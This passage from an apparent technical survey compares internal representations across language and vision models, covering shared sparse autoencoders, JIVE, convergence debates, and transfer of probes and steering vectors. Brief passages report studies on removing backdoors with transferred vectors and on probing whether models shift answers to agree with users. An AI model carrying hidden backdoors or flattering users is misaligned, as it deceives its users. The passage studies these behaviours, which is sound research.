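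In half of the training steps, one randomly chosen model alone selects the latents (solo selection). Each decoder must reconstruct its own model's activations both from that model's latents and from the other models' latents. This trains each latent to have the same meaning in every model.

Ognev and colleagues compared SharedSAE with two methods developed for image models. *Universal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), or USAE, trains one shared set of latents to reconstruct every model's activations, encoding the activations of one randomly chosen model at each step. *SPARC* (Nasiri-Sarvi, Rivaz and Hosseini, 2025) adds up the models' encoder outputs to select one set of latents for all of them. It does not balance the models' influence or train any model's encoder to select latents by itself.

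| Method | Variance explained, joint selection | Variance explained, solo selection | Median correlation, joint selection | Median correlation, solo selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate SAEs, matched afterwards | – | 83.1% | – | 0.43 |
| SharedSAE | 79.9% | 80.3% | 0.90 | 0.79 |
| SPARC | 73.2% | 61.3% | 0.94 | 0.00 |
| USAE | – | 76.0% | – | 0.00 |

With solo selection, SharedSAE explains 96.6 per cent as much variance as the separate SAEs. The median correlation between a latent's activations in two models over the same windows is 1.8 times as high for SharedSAE as for the separate SAEs.

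### Why solo selection is the fairer test

Joint selection builds in some of the agreement. It makes a latent zero on the same windows in every model, and the correlation includes those zeros. Suppose joint selection activates a latent on a fraction p of the windows, with activations that have mean μ and standard deviation σ but are unrelated between the models. The correlation over all windows is then

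(1 − p)μ² / ((1 − p)μ² + σ²).

With p = 0.01 and σ = μ/2, this is 0.80, although the models share only the selection of windows. SPARC's 0.94 under joint selection is therefore less impressive than it looks. Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues also found that none of their latents was active in only some of the models, but their selection rule largely guarantees this result.

Under solo selection, each model's encoder selects latents using only that model's activations. With SharedSAE, the four models' selections had 59 of 128 latents in common on an average window, compared with about 3 expected by chance.

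SPARC's median of zero overstates its failure, though. Its four models still had 49 of 128 latents in common per window. Gemma-3 selected fewer than 8,000 different latents, while the others selected between 23,000 and 31,000, many of them rarely. In pairs that included Gemma-3, the median correlation was 0.74 to 0.77, because the median covered only the frequent latents. The correlations also come from a version of SPARC trained for only 8 passes over the data, while SharedSAE had trained until it stopped improving.

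The factor of 1.8 also partly reflects how the SAEs were trained. SharedSAE's objective rewards agreement, while nothing in the training of separate SAEs pushes them toward the same latents. Even two separate SAEs trained on Qwen3 reached a median correlation of only 0.77 after matching, so some of the disagreement between models comes from the SAEs. High solo correlations show that every model contains enough information to compute the same latents, but studying each model alone might not have yielded those latents.

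Still, the agreement does not seem to depend on the training texts. On Wikipedia articles, the median solo correlation was 0.72.

### What SharedSAE found to be specific

The latents that all four models use on a window explain 72.5 per cent of the variance on average. The same number of each model's strongest latents explains 74.6 per cent, so the shared latents include most of the important ones.

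Most of the latents that seemed specific to one model were artefacts of a small sample. Of the 1,397 that seemed specific on 20,000 windows, 305 still did on 100,000 windows, 497 turned out to be shared, and the rest fell below the threshold for use.

Selection can also hide weak responses. Ognev and colleagues therefore took the 66 specific latents with the lowest or undefined correlations and examined the encoders' outputs without selection. At least one other model responded clearly in 41 cases and weakly in one. Only the remaining 24 latents, 0.07 per cent of the dictionary, were active in a single model, and 21 of these belonged to Gemma-3.

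This is good evidence against counting exclusive latents from a small sample, but it does not show that the models have almost no model-specific structure. Training pushes every latent to work in all four models, so model-specific structure is likely to end up in the 20 per cent of variance that the dictionary does not explain.

### Attaching another model

After SharedSAE is trained, a new model can be added without changing the dictionary. The original models' latents stay fixed, and training updates only the new model's encoder, decoder and constants. In JIVE's terms, this fits the new model's loadings to existing score patterns.

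Ognev and colleagues left out each of the four models in turn and attached it afterwards. With solo selection, the attached models kept 97 to 98 per cent of the variance explained by their own SAEs. Qwen3.5-2B, which uses a different kind of attention in three quarters of its blocks, also reached 97 per cent, but only about 43 per cent when its encoder was never trained to select latents on its own. Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and Tencent's Hunyuan-1.8B matched their own SAEs.

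The practical benefit is that descriptions of latents can carry over to new models. In one test, separate descriptions from the four original models agreed for 88 of 90 latents. The researchers had chosen many of these latents because their activations were highly correlated, so agreement across the whole dictionary is probably lower. In an automatic evaluation of a broader sample, only 10.6 per cent of the shared descriptions were clear enough to keep, about the same share as for separate SAEs.

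### Matching dictionaries after training

Before shared dictionaries, researchers trained one SAE per model and matched the latents afterwards. *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (Lan, Torr and colleagues, 2024) paired each latent with the one in another model whose activations correlated most strongly with its own. It then tested whether the two models arrange the directions of paired latents similarly. In middle layers, the similarity was high and well above that of random pairs.

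They could compare only models with the same tokenizer, such as two sizes of Pythia. They also removed pairs that responded mainly to punctuation or padding, which raised the scores considerably, and pairs whose strongest tokens had no word in common. The result therefore describes selected good matches, not whole dictionaries.

A 2026 blog post, *Features of SAEs are universal*, argues that the features of two models match only up to an unknown rotation. The full study, *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026), covers a bracket-matching transformer with 104,000 parameters and nine training runs of Pythia-70m that differ only in their random seeds. An SAE from one run usually failed on another run's activations, often doing worse than predicting their mean. After a Procrustes rotation aligned the two runs, the SAE explained 98 to 99 per cent of the variance in the small transformer and 85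 to 99 per cent in Pythia. The rotations looked uniformly random.

An SAE's failure without a rotation is unsurprising because the axes of the residual stream are largely arbitrary. The success after rotation is weaker evidence than it seems, because Gaussian noise with the right mean and covariance scored 94 to 98 per cent in the post's own baseline. A high score might therefore show only that the rotation aligned the models' strongest directions, not that individual latents correspond. Checking whether the same latents are active on the same texts would be a more direct test.

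McCann also reports that the latents' directions in different Pythia runs had an average best cosine similarity of 0.91 to 0.93 before any rotation was applied. This is hard to explain if the runs' activations differ by a random rotation, since the best match among several thousand latents would then typically have a cosine of about 0.2. One possible explanation is that the SAEs started from the same initial weights and many latents barely moved during training.

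The scope is also narrow, because the runs share an architecture and training data, and the main comparison in the small transformer fixed the input and output weights to be identical. A rotation alone cannot account for differences in width or features between models. Crosscoders and JIVE avoid this problem by fitting separate directions for each model.

### JIVE and crosscoders compared

| | JIVE | Crosscoder |
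|---|---|---|
| Main assumption | A few strong patterns describe each model | Each text activates only a few of many features |
| Patterns it can find | Weighted sums of the coordinates | Weighted sums with negative values set to zero |
| What it determines | Joint and individual subspaces, for given ranks | Single directions, which can vary between training runs |
| Meaning of "individual" | Perpendicular to the joint patterns, with no pattern common to every model's individual part | A latent with little or no loading in the other models |
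| Common false "individual" results | Refinements of shared concepts, patterns below the cutoff in one model | Weak loadings set to zero, shared patterns split into two latents |
| Common false "shared" results | Too few texts, a loose noise limit, text length | Joint selection, competition that favours shared latents |

JIVE and a crosscoder can disagree even without noise. Suppose a second model represents football, cooking and law with three separate coordinates. Both models distinguish the same topics, but the second model's score space has three dimensions and the first's has two. JIVE finds two joint patterns and one individual pattern for the second model, proportional to (1, 1, 1, −3), which separates texts on any of the three topics from the remaining text. A crosscoder can represent all three topics with shared latents alone.

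A crosscoder also doesn't have to split the criminal-law feature from the earlier example, because its latents can be correlated. JIVE is better suited to broad distinctions such as English versus French, which it can represent with one pattern. A sparse dictionary would need a latent for each language, and every text would activate one of them.

Both methods can mistake a weak pattern for a missing one, so it helps to check their results against each other. For an exclusive latent, one can use the other model's activations on new texts to predict the latent's activations, taking a weighted sum and setting negative values to zero. If the prediction is good, the other model also contains the pattern. For an individual pattern from JIVE, one can check whether it is a weighted sum of latents that both models share, as (1, 1, 1, −3) is after centring.

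## Whether models share structure because of the world, the data or the architecture

It is tempting to read a joint pattern as a sign that several models have discovered the same thing about the world. That reading depends on three premises:

- The models learned the pattern independently of each other.
- The test texts would not produce it in any model that processed them.
- The architecture and the tokenizer would not produce it either.

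If all of these hold, the models probably learned the pattern from something their training data have in common, such as the world people write about or the task of predicting text. This argument relies on ruling out alternatives, so one that nobody has checked could still explain the pattern. "World" and "data" are also not fully separate explanations, because a language model learns about the world only through text. But one can test whether a pattern persists as the models' training data have less and less in common.

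### Models that are not independent

Many large models learn partly from the same web pages. Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) note in *Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models* that GPT, Jamba, Llama, PaLM and Phi all used parts of Common Crawl, an archive of the web. To test whether shared data makes models' representations more similar, they trained pairs of models on datasets that shared a chosen fraction of examples. The pairs included small GPT-style models trained on Shakespeare or on simple stories. In nearly all the models and datasets, more overlap in the data went with higher similarity. More overlap between the models' tasks also went with higher similarity, and the two together had the strongest effect.

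For the language models, however, a "task" in this study is a corpus, such as Shakespeare or program code, so two models with more tasks in common also have more training text in common. Li and colleagues separated task from data only for images, by giving the same pictures different labels. Their language results therefore support the idea that shared data make models similar, but can't show how sharing a task would affect models trained on different data.

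Models can also share structure because one was derived from another. A developer may start a small model from the weights of a larger one, or train it to imitate the larger model's outputs, which is called distillation. Bello and colleagues transferred steering directions between two Gemma models, but these are not independent, because Google used distillation to train the smaller Gemma 2 models. Their hypothesis covers only models with the same tokenizer and training data. In such a family, even a quirk of the larger model could appear as a joint pattern.

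### Patterns that come from the test texts

Some patterns in the texts are so obvious that a model can represent them with almost no learning. Word length and rarity explained much of the apparent agreement on categories in the study by Gabriel and colleagues. Untrained models provide a more general test, because whatever they share cannot come from learning.

Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, compared 14 language models on 800 reasoning problems, using the activation at the last token of each problem. The average CKA was 0.61 between the trained models and 0.86 between the same models with random weights. They conclude that much of the similarity comes from the architecture and that training makes models less similar.

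The texts seem at least as likely a cause as the architecture. Suppose an untrained model gives every token a random vector and its layers mostly average these vectors. Random vectors in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular, so the similarity of two texts depends almost entirely on the tokens they share. If two texts each contain ten distinct tokens and share three of them, their cosine similarity is about 0.3 in any such model. All such models would arrange the texts by token overlap, whatever their architecture.

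CKA may also exaggerate the result. Shi and colleagues show that the expected CKA between two unrelated models is roughly their effective dimension (the number of directions over which the variation is spread) divided by the number of texts. With 3,000 independent, equally strong coordinates and 800 texts, that is 0.79. Real activations vary in far fewer directions, so the true chance level is probably much lower, but it may differ between trained and untrained models. Neighbour overlap doesn't have this problem, since its chance level here is below 0.01. The overlap was also higher without training (0.59 compared with 0.44), so untrained models do seem to share a good deal of structure on these problems. Shang and colleagues, however, found almost no similarity between untrained networks, perhaps because whitening gives the few patterns due to common words the same weight as each of the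 hundreds of others.

Trained models may still use a pattern that untrained models share. Program code has its own vocabulary, so "contains code" will probably be a joint pattern with or without training, and a trained model surely uses it. But finding that pattern in trained models is not evidence that they learned the same thing.

Word overlap can't fully explain why trained models share structure, though. Wu and Khosla (2026), in *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models*, compared 16 language models by ranking the distances between sentences in each and correlating the ranks. Agreement fell when they reduced sentences to shuffled lists of their content words, although this left the overlap in content words between sentences about the same. Agreement also depended on the sentences compared. The average correlation was 0.48 for a varied set and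 0.50 within groups of paraphrases, but only 0.33 within groups of sentences with the same grammatical form but different content.

### What the architecture and the tokenizer contribute

The best controlled experiments on language models concern numbers. *Convergent Evolution* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) examined the vectors that models assign to the numbers from 0 to 999. In every pretrained model tested, including transformers, Mamba, and the word embeddings GloVe and fastText, these vectors contain components that repeat every 2, 5 and 10 numbers. The raw frequencies of the numbers in the training text have the same periods, so these components are not by themselves evidence that the models learned something about arithmetic.

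They then used a stricter test, which was whether a linear classifier could predict a number's last digit from its vector. For this test, they trained models with about 300 million parameters on 10 billion tokens of web text, changing one thing at a time. The scores below range from 0 (chance) to 100 (perfect classification).

| Model and training | Score for the last digit |
|---|---|
| Transformer with the Muon optimiser | 85 |
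| Same, with the AdamW optimiser | 72 |
| Gated DeltaNet, a linear recurrent network, with Muon | 78 |
| Mamba-2 with Muon | 77 |
| LSTM, an older recurrent network, with AdamW | near 0 |
| Transformer, at most one number in each training sequence | 45 |
| Transformer, numbers swapped between sequences | 29 |
| Transformer, every number replaced by a random draw with the same frequencies | near 0 |

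The repeating components appeared in all these models, including the two that failed. Number frequencies alone can therefore produce a pattern that looks universal. Whether the last digit is readable depends on the data, the architecture and, less strongly, the optimiser. JIVE is closer to this stricter test of readability, because a joint pattern must be readable from every model as a weighted sum.

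The tokenizer can also lead models to learn the same structure. Fu and colleagues trained transformers only on addition, using numbers of up to nine digits. When each number was split into several tokens, both optimisers produced the same periodic structure. When each number was a single token, the structure depended on the optimiser and the random seed. The periods also depended on the number base. Models trained on base-10 numbers learned periods of 2, 5 and 10, those trained on base 15 learned 3, 5 and 15, and those trained on base 16 learned none reliably. A joint pattern for the last digit would therefore reflect a human convention for writing numbers, even though all the models did learn it.

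Token position can also create patterns that models share. In nearly all generative models, each token draws only on earlier ones, so activations tend to change along a text. Text length can therefore appear in JIVE's joint component even without massive activations.

Comparisons of existing models are harder to interpret because models with different architectures tend to differ in training data too. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) found that architecture family predicted agreement between models better than developer or data source did, but it compared only four models. Related concepts clustered robustly in three of them, while true synonyms with different wording did so only in Mistral. This suggests that the structure the models share reflects which words occur together more than what the words mean.

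### The dispute over the Platonic representation hypothesis

Huh and colleagues tried to avoid the effect of shared data by comparing language models with image models, using 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia and the ten nearest neighbours of each. More capable language models agreed better with image models. They argued that this happens because fewer representations suit a model that must handle more tasks, so capable models end up with similar representations, which reflect the world that both the pictures and the text depict.

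*Back into Plato's Cave* shows that much of this agreement disappears in larger collections. For one pair of an image model and a language model, the overlap between nearest neighbours fell from 0.135 with 1,024 candidates to 0.008 with 15 million. Pairs of language models and pairs of image models kept an overlap between 0.35 and 0.62. Larger collections test finer distinctions. The overlap stayed stable when the number of neighbours was always 1 per cent of the collection. Image and language models therefore seem to agree on broad categories but much less on distinctions within them.

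The same study extended the analysis to 55 language models. On reasoning and knowledge benchmarks, recent models did not follow the line fitted to the older ones, and agreement with image models levelled off. The trend partly continued on two measures closer to plain language modelling.

It also found that, for object photographs with long captions, the correlation between the two models' distances was highest, at 0.75, with only the three strongest components of each model. With all components, the correlation fell to 0.55, although the weaker components were not noise. If JIVE gave a similar result, it would find a few strong joint patterns and large individual parts.

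Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found two ways in which model size inflates similarity scores. Wider models have a higher chance level on measures such as CKA, as in the calculation for untrained models above. Deeper models offer more pairs of layers, and researchers often report only the best pair, which can be high by luck. Gröger and colleagues therefore shuffle the texts many times, repeat the whole search for the best pair each time, and record the level τ that about 95 per cent of the results stay below. They replace a score s by

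max(0, (s − τ) / (1 − τ)).

With τ = 0.4, a score of 0.5 becomes 0.17. The paper applied this rescaling to 204 pairs of an image model and a language model. For CKA, the correlation between the score and the language model's capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, but for neighbour overlap it stayed near 0.85. The paper proposed the "Aristotelian" hypothesis that models converge on which items are neighbours but not on the overall geometry.

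*Back into Plato's Cave* objects that ten neighbours among 1,024 items are already 1 per cent of the collection, so what Gröger and colleagues call local agreement would be the same coarse agreement on categories.

Shi and colleagues dispute the correction. In shuffled data, the best pair of layers tends to be the one with the highest effective dimension, which may not be the pair that really agrees. If that dimension grows quickly with model size, the correction can remove a real trend. In the LLaMA-1 family, the rank correlation between CKA and model size went from 0.68 to −0.85 after the correction, while in the Pythia family it hardly changed (0.93 before and 0.89 after). At a fixed layer, the corrected trend kept its sign in all four families they tested. Preprocessing mattered just as much. In the BLOOMZ family, the fixed-layer trend was 0.70 with Huh and colleagues' preprocessing,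 which clips extreme values, and −1.00 without the clipping. Some of these families have only three sizes, so none of the trends is precise.

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) argues for a broader convergence. It links all the items in each model through the shortest possible network and finds that these networks also converge, though exact distances converge less. But in measurements by Shi and colleagues, about 88 per cent of the links that two models shared joined an item to its nearest neighbour, so comparing the networks adds little to measuring neighbour overlap.

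Image and language models seem to agree on coarse structure, but the claim that they are converging on one detailed representation looks weak. This doesn't count against joint patterns between language models, which agree much more closely. Their agreement is weaker evidence about the world, though, because shared text, tokenization and architecture could all explain it. Wu and Khosla found that language models, too, agree mostly on the broad layout. The correlation was about 0.53 over all pairs of web texts and 0.10 over only the closest neighbours. Part of that drop may be statistical, since restricting a comparison to short distances lowers the correlation even if the models disagree equally at every distance.

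The protocol suggested earlier for four language models largely avoids the effects of width and depth, because it keeps the same number of components in every model and fixes the layer in advance.

### Universal dimensions in 162 vision models

The largest test of causes comes from vision. Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, analysed 162 networks on 22,248 photographs, 12 for each of 1,854 kinds of object. For each network, they took the activations of the second-to-last layer and computed a table S of similarities between all the images. They then approximated it as

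S ≈ W Wᵀ,

where W has 50 columns without negative entries. Each column, or dimension, is a score pattern that says how strongly each image expresses something, such as being an animal or being red.

To measure how universal each dimension is, they paired the 50 dimensions of each network one to one with those of every other network. They then averaged the squared cosine between a dimension and its partners, and corrected for chance by shuffling the images. The scores ranged from almost 0 to 0.54, while repeated analyses of the same network typically reached 0.84. Even the most universal dimensions were therefore far from identical across networks.

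People then looked at the 64 strongest images for each of 1,059 dimensions. They found no interpretable theme in 78 per cent of the least universal dimensions, compared with 4 per cent of the most universal ones. Of the most universal dimensions, 80 per cent grouped images by kind of object or meaning, sometimes together with appearance. The least universal dimensions that were interpretable more often reflected colour or texture.

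However, removing a model-specific dimension from a network's similarity table reduced the explained variance about as much as removing a universal one, and a dimension's universality had almost no correlation with the size of the reduction. If language models resemble these networks, their individual JIVE components will be large and hard to label.

To look for causes, Mahner and colleagues compared groups of networks that differed mainly in one respect.

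| What differed | Networks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | 64 | No significant difference between four types |
| Visual task | 23 | Large differences; recognising objects and scenes gave the most universal dimensions |
| Self-supervised method | 10 | Contrastive methods scored higher, but not significantly after correction |
| Training with or without language | 9 | No significant difference |
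| ImageNet with 1,000 or 21,000 classes | 12 | No difference |
| Web dataset for CLIP models | 7 | Unusually small differences |

Neither size nor accuracy predicted a network's universality, but untrained networks scored near the bottom. Networks with more universal dimensions better predicted activity in the visual cortex of macaques (a correlation of 0.74) and human judgements of similarity (0.76). Mahner and colleagues conclude that no single design choice accounts for universality and suggest that the dimensions reflect the visual world.

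The result for architecture is fairly convincing, but the objective clearly matters. Task type explained an estimated 60 per cent of the differences among the 23 networks with the same design and images. In the comparison of self-supervised methods, the groups differed by 1.76 standard deviations, so ten networks were probably too few for a firm conclusion. Training data can matter too. In a further set of four networks, one trained only on faces scored 0.056, while those trained on varied objects scored just over 0.10. Some dimensions may also look specific because the factorisation divided the same similarities differently in two networks. JIVE avoids that problem by comparing whole subspaces.

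These results may not carry over to language models. The photographs show single objects, and many of the networks learned to name objects, so it is unsurprising that the networks share structure for object categories in the layer just before the output. Texts have no equally obvious set of categories. The vision networks also differed widely in their tasks and data, whereas most language models are transformers trained to predict the next token on overlapping web text. A pattern found in 162 language models could therefore have many more common causes. Untrained language models may also share a good deal of structure, probably because identical tokens recur in many texts, whereas untrained vision networks shared almost none.

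### Individual patterns with trivial causes

An individual pattern suggests that one model learned something the others did not. But the same result can appear when models of different sizes share a pattern and truncation keeps it only in the larger model.

The choice of layer can also make shared structure look individual. Usama and Chang split each model's layers at the first point where a classifier could predict better than chance whether the model would answer correctly. The average CKA between models was 0.88 before this point and 0.27 after it. Layers at half depth in two models may lie on opposite sides of this point, so one should look for a pattern in several layers of the other model before calling it individual.

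Training can also change the strength of a pattern without changing what a model represents. Shi and colleagues trained pairs of linear autoencoders by plain gradient descent, each on its own sample of data. None of the 48 pairs passed their tests for similar neighbours, distances or CKA at any sample size. But with 4,096 or more training examples, the two score spaces agreed reliably. JIVE would correctly put everything into the joint part here, as long as truncation didn't interfere. Truncation could interfere because the autoencoders stretched some directions about twice as much as others.

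A different training objective can even add patterns. Shi and colleagues prove that, in an idealised setting, two contrastive objectives (which train a model to tell matching pairs of inputs from mismatched ones) lead to similarities related by an exponential function. If a model carries only the language and question patterns of the earlier four-text example, equally strongly, its similarities between texts are 1, 0 and −1. With the simplest setting, the exponential turns these into 1, 0.37 and 0.14. A second model with the transformed similarities has an additional pattern, (1, −1, −1, 1)/2, which holds 19 per cent of its variation. JIVE would classify this pattern as individual. On these texts it is identical to the topic pattern, although it is only a combination of language and question. This matters mainly for comparisons that include text-embedding models, since generative models mostly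 have the same objective.

### A design that separates the explanations

Researchers can separate these causes by training small models for the purpose, but not by comparing existing commercial models, whose developers change the data, tokenizer and architecture together. Some studies have already varied only the random seed. In *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025), four small models with different seeds developed the same large-scale structure. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (2025) compared models' predictions instead of their activations, and found that the models did not converge steadily during training and that larger models converged faster. Comparisons should therefore use models at the same stage of training.

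*Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) trained a Pythia transformer, a Mamba model and an RWKV model (a modern recurrent network) with each of six seeds. All 18 models have 130 to 169 million parameters and use the same tokenizer. For each seed, the three models were trained on the same sequences in the same order, about 2.1 billion tokens in total. Running AJIVE on all 153 pairs of models would show whether the 45 pairs with the same architecture have more joint patterns than the 108 mixed pairs.

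A fuller design would vary four things:

- the architecture, using the same three types
- the tokenizer, using two with different vocabularies
- the training text, using one half of a web corpus, the other half, a collection of books, and random tokens drawn with the frequencies of the first half
- the random seed, using three for each combination.

This makes 72 models. If they were the same size as the existing set and trained for as long, training them all would take perhaps 200 hours on one data-centre GPU. An untrained copy of each design would serve as a control.

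Suppose that two models trained on the first half of the web corpus, differing only in their seed, have 20 joint patterns out of 50. If a single cause were responsible for all 20, changing one more thing would give these numbers:

| Cause | Other half of web text | Books | Random tokens | Other tokenizer | Other architecture | Both untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same training documents | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
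| Habits of web text | 20 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Word frequencies in training | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Tokenizer | 20 | 20 | 20 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Architecture | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Test texts alone | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Common content of the training texts | 20 | 20 | 0 | 20 | 20 | 0 |

The row for word frequencies is based on the assumption that common words are about equally common in books. In the last column, the two untrained models have the same architecture and tokenizer.

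Real results would be mixed. The number of shared patterns might fall to 12 when the corpus, tokenizer and architecture all differ, and untrained models might share 4 of those 12. The remaining 8 would be the best candidates for common content. One would also have to compare the joint spaces directly to check that the patterns are the same each time, because two comparisons can find the same number of patterns but different ones. The 1,000 or more pairs of trained models are not independent observations, because the same model appears in many pairs, so uncertainty should be estimated by resampling models instead of pairs.

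As in the earlier protocol, pairs of models that differ only in their seed are the baseline for the individual parts. If the models in these pairs have 30 individual patterns out of 50 and models with different architectures have 32, the difference in architecture has added very little.

Content that different corpora share may still reflect how people write rather than the world. Books and web pages both write numbers in base 10, so a joint pattern for the last digit would pass every test in the table. A further test is to swap the names "France" and "Japan" throughout one training corpus. If a joint pattern separates texts about the two countries, and its values for them switch in models trained on the altered corpus, then the pattern depends on what the training texts said about the countries, not on the form of their names. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that agreement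 between models isn't enough to establish what a representation is about, and that one also has to look at how a model uses it in a task.

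## When a shared or individual factor can be trusted as a feature

Before trusting a factor as a feature, one should ask four separate questions about it:

1. Does it recur when one repeats the analysis on new texts?
2. Does it have a meaning, so that a short description predicts its scores on unseen texts?
3. Does the model use it, so that changing the activations along its loading changes the output in a way that fits the description?
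4. Does the same test support the same conclusion in another model?

For a truly individual factor, the answer to question 4 should be no.

A factor can pass any of these tests and fail the next. The stability checks described earlier test whether a factor recurs, but a stable factor can still have a misleading label. If most of the French texts in a collection are questions, being in French is correlated with being a question, and a joint factor may mix the two. The mixture will recur in every sample from that collection, but someone who labels the factor "French" will predict the wrong scores for French statements.

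A factor can have a meaning without being used, as in models A and B from the earlier examples. Suppose the next layer of model A multiplies the three centred coordinates by 1/3, −2/3 and 2/3 and adds them to get (3, −3, 3, −3), which depends only on whether the text is a question. Suppose the next layer of model B subtracts the second coordinate from the first to get (2, −2, −2, 2), which is the topic. Language is joint, has an obvious meaning and holds 80 per cent of the variation in both models, but removing it would change neither result. Both results depend entirely on the individual patterns, which hold only 20 per cent. The question pattern is also an example of a factor that is used but does not transfer, since model A relies on it and model B lacks it.

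### Reading a concept and changing it

A probe is a weighted sum of activations that separates texts with some property from texts without it. Steering adds a direction to the activations in order to change the output. Researchers often use one direction for both purposes. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested whether this is justified in instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B. They compared directions of the form

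w_λ ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀),

where μ₁ and μ₀ are the mean activations of texts with and without the property, Σ is the covariance within the two groups and I is the identity matrix. With a small λ, the formula avoids directions along which texts of the same group vary a lot. With a very large λ, it gives the plain difference between the means.

| | Best probe | Difference between means |
|---|---|---|
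| Pairs of texts ranked correctly (chance is 50%) | 96–98% | 60–89% |
| Steering effect for truthfulness | 21–64% | 100% |
| Steering effect for sentiment | 99–111% | 100% |

Steering effects are measured relative to the effect of steering with the difference between the means. To make the comparison fair, the researchers set the strength of each direction so that all of them changed the model's predictions on neutral sentences by the same amount. The best direction for steering was always closer to the difference between the means than the best probe was. For truthfulness, the best probe ranked nearly every pair of texts correctly but worked poorly for changing the model's answers.

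When a JIVE pattern has only two values, its loading is proportional to the difference between the mean activations of the two groups. In model A, the centred activations average (4, 4, 2) for the English texts and (−4, −4, −2) for the French ones. The difference between these means points along the language loading, (2/3, 2/3, 1/3). The loading therefore seems a reasonable first choice for steering, while the weights that best recover the pattern from the activations may point in a different direction. Recovering a joint pattern accurately from a model's activations is little evidence that the model uses it.

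### Carrying directions to another model

Several studies have used learned maps to transfer steering directions between models. Oozeer, Nathawani and colleagues (2025) tested this with Llama, Qwen and Gemma models in *Activation Space Interventions Can Be Transferred Between Large Language Models*. Their vectors, which removed backdoors (hidden behaviours that a trigger sets off) or made a model refuse harmful requests, changed the outputs predictably after the transfer. The researchers also proposed a harder task, "corrupted capabilities", in which fine-tuning ties useful knowledge to a backdoor. The aim is to separate the two, so a vector that simply disrupts the model would fail.

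Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, transferred between Gemma 2 2B and 9B vectors that change the language of the model's reply. Bello and colleagues also transferred between Gemma models.

Sadeghi and Becker fitted linear maps between three models on 12,800 neutral texts, without labels for truthfulness or sentiment, and tested how well probes and steering directions transferred through them. Transferred probes kept 81 to 91 per cent of the above-chance performance of the target model's own probe. Transferred steering directions had 44 to 93 per cent of the effect of the target's own direction, and kept less than the probes in 11 of 12 comparisons. Part of this gap comes from the scale, since nearly perfect probes leave little room for differences. On a scale without that ceiling, probes kept 65 to 79 per cent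 and were ahead in 9 of 12 comparisons. Most comparisons were inconclusive by the criteria the researchers had set in advance. It seems likely but not certain that directions for reading a concept transfer better between models than directions for changing it.

Probes for properties of the input transfer between models better than probes for a model's behaviour. Alpman and Altun (2026), in *Train Once, Transfer Where?*, tested all 30 ordered pairs of six models, using rotations fitted on 600 sentences. For input properties, such as whether a request is unsafe, simple probes kept 94 to 99.5 per cent of their above-chance performance after transfer. They did worse at predicting whether the target model would change its answer to agree with the user, partly because the models give in on different questions. A logistic probe trained on the target itself ranked 82 per cent of pairs of examples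 correctly, compared with 62 per cent for a transferred one. Joint patterns probably also favour input properties, because all the models receive the same texts but don't all behave the same way.

A map can predict activations well without transferring probes well. Alpman and Altun also tried maps more flexible than a rotation. These fitted the activations better but transferred probes less well, because they shrink some directions much more than others. The study covered only reading activations, because writing rotated states back into the target model had failed their criteria in preliminary experiments.

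### Averaged directions and borrowed labels

Kim and Han (2026), in *Cross-Family Universality of Behavioral Axes via Anchor-Projected Representations*, use a method close to JIVE. They describe each direction by its cosine similarity to a model's activations on each of 300 fixed prompts, called anchors. In JIVE's terms, these 300 numbers are a score pattern over the anchors. They average the patterns of four models and use the averaged scores as weights to sum a fifth model's anchor activations. This weighted sum gives the pattern's loading in the fifth model without labelled examples for that model.

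The table gives the change in Mistral 7B's behaviour between strong steering against a direction and strong steering along it.

| Behaviour | Averaged direction | Mistral's own direction | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal, same benchmark | +0.22 | +0.31 | +0.03 |
| Refusal, new benchmark (XSTest) | +0.46 | +0.55 | +0.02 |
| Positive sentiment | +0.23 | +0.50 | +0.07 |
| Gender bias | +0.12 | −0.08 | +0.09 |
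| Correct maths answers | −0.01 | +0.03 | −0.01 |

The results for refusal and sentiment are good evidence of transfer, because random directions had little effect. For gender bias, the averaged direction did hardly better than a random one. In maths, strong steering with either sign reduced accuracy from 64 per cent to 15 per cent or less, even with a random direction. The refusal figures also need some care, because they count every answer that a safety classifier judges harmless, and because most of the change on the first benchmark came from steering against refusal. Steering towards refusal raised the rate only from 0.81 to 0.86.

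Some of the ten directions may be mislabelled. The "toxicity" direction contrasts online comments with news articles, and the "factual" one contrasts exam questions with opinion surveys, so a probe for either could succeed by recognising the source of the text. Kim and Han chose each model's layer to maximise the similarity between models, so the average similarity of 0.79 among Llama, Qwen, Mistral and Phi is probably too high. However, detection worked about equally well at a fixed depth.

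Gemma 2 9B was an outlier, with an average similarity of only 0.19 to the other four models. When it was the unseen model, a classifier picked the right behaviour out of ten only 16 per cent of the time. This may be partly due to the method, because a few coordinates with very large values could dominate the cosines. Sadeghi and Becker used linear maps to transfer probes to and from a newer Gemma without a similar failure.

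Labels can also transfer from one model to another. In *Atlas-Alignment*, Puri, Berend and colleagues (2025) matched a labelled sparse autoencoder for Gemma 2 2B to three versions of Llama 3.1 8B, using 500,000 text sequences. For each label, they looked up the most similar Llama feature and the text that activates it most. In every version, the feature matched to the chess label responded most strongly to writing about chess. The matches for the dreams label were less precise. In one version, the top text was about a hallucination in a car, and in another, about someone falling asleep on a plane.

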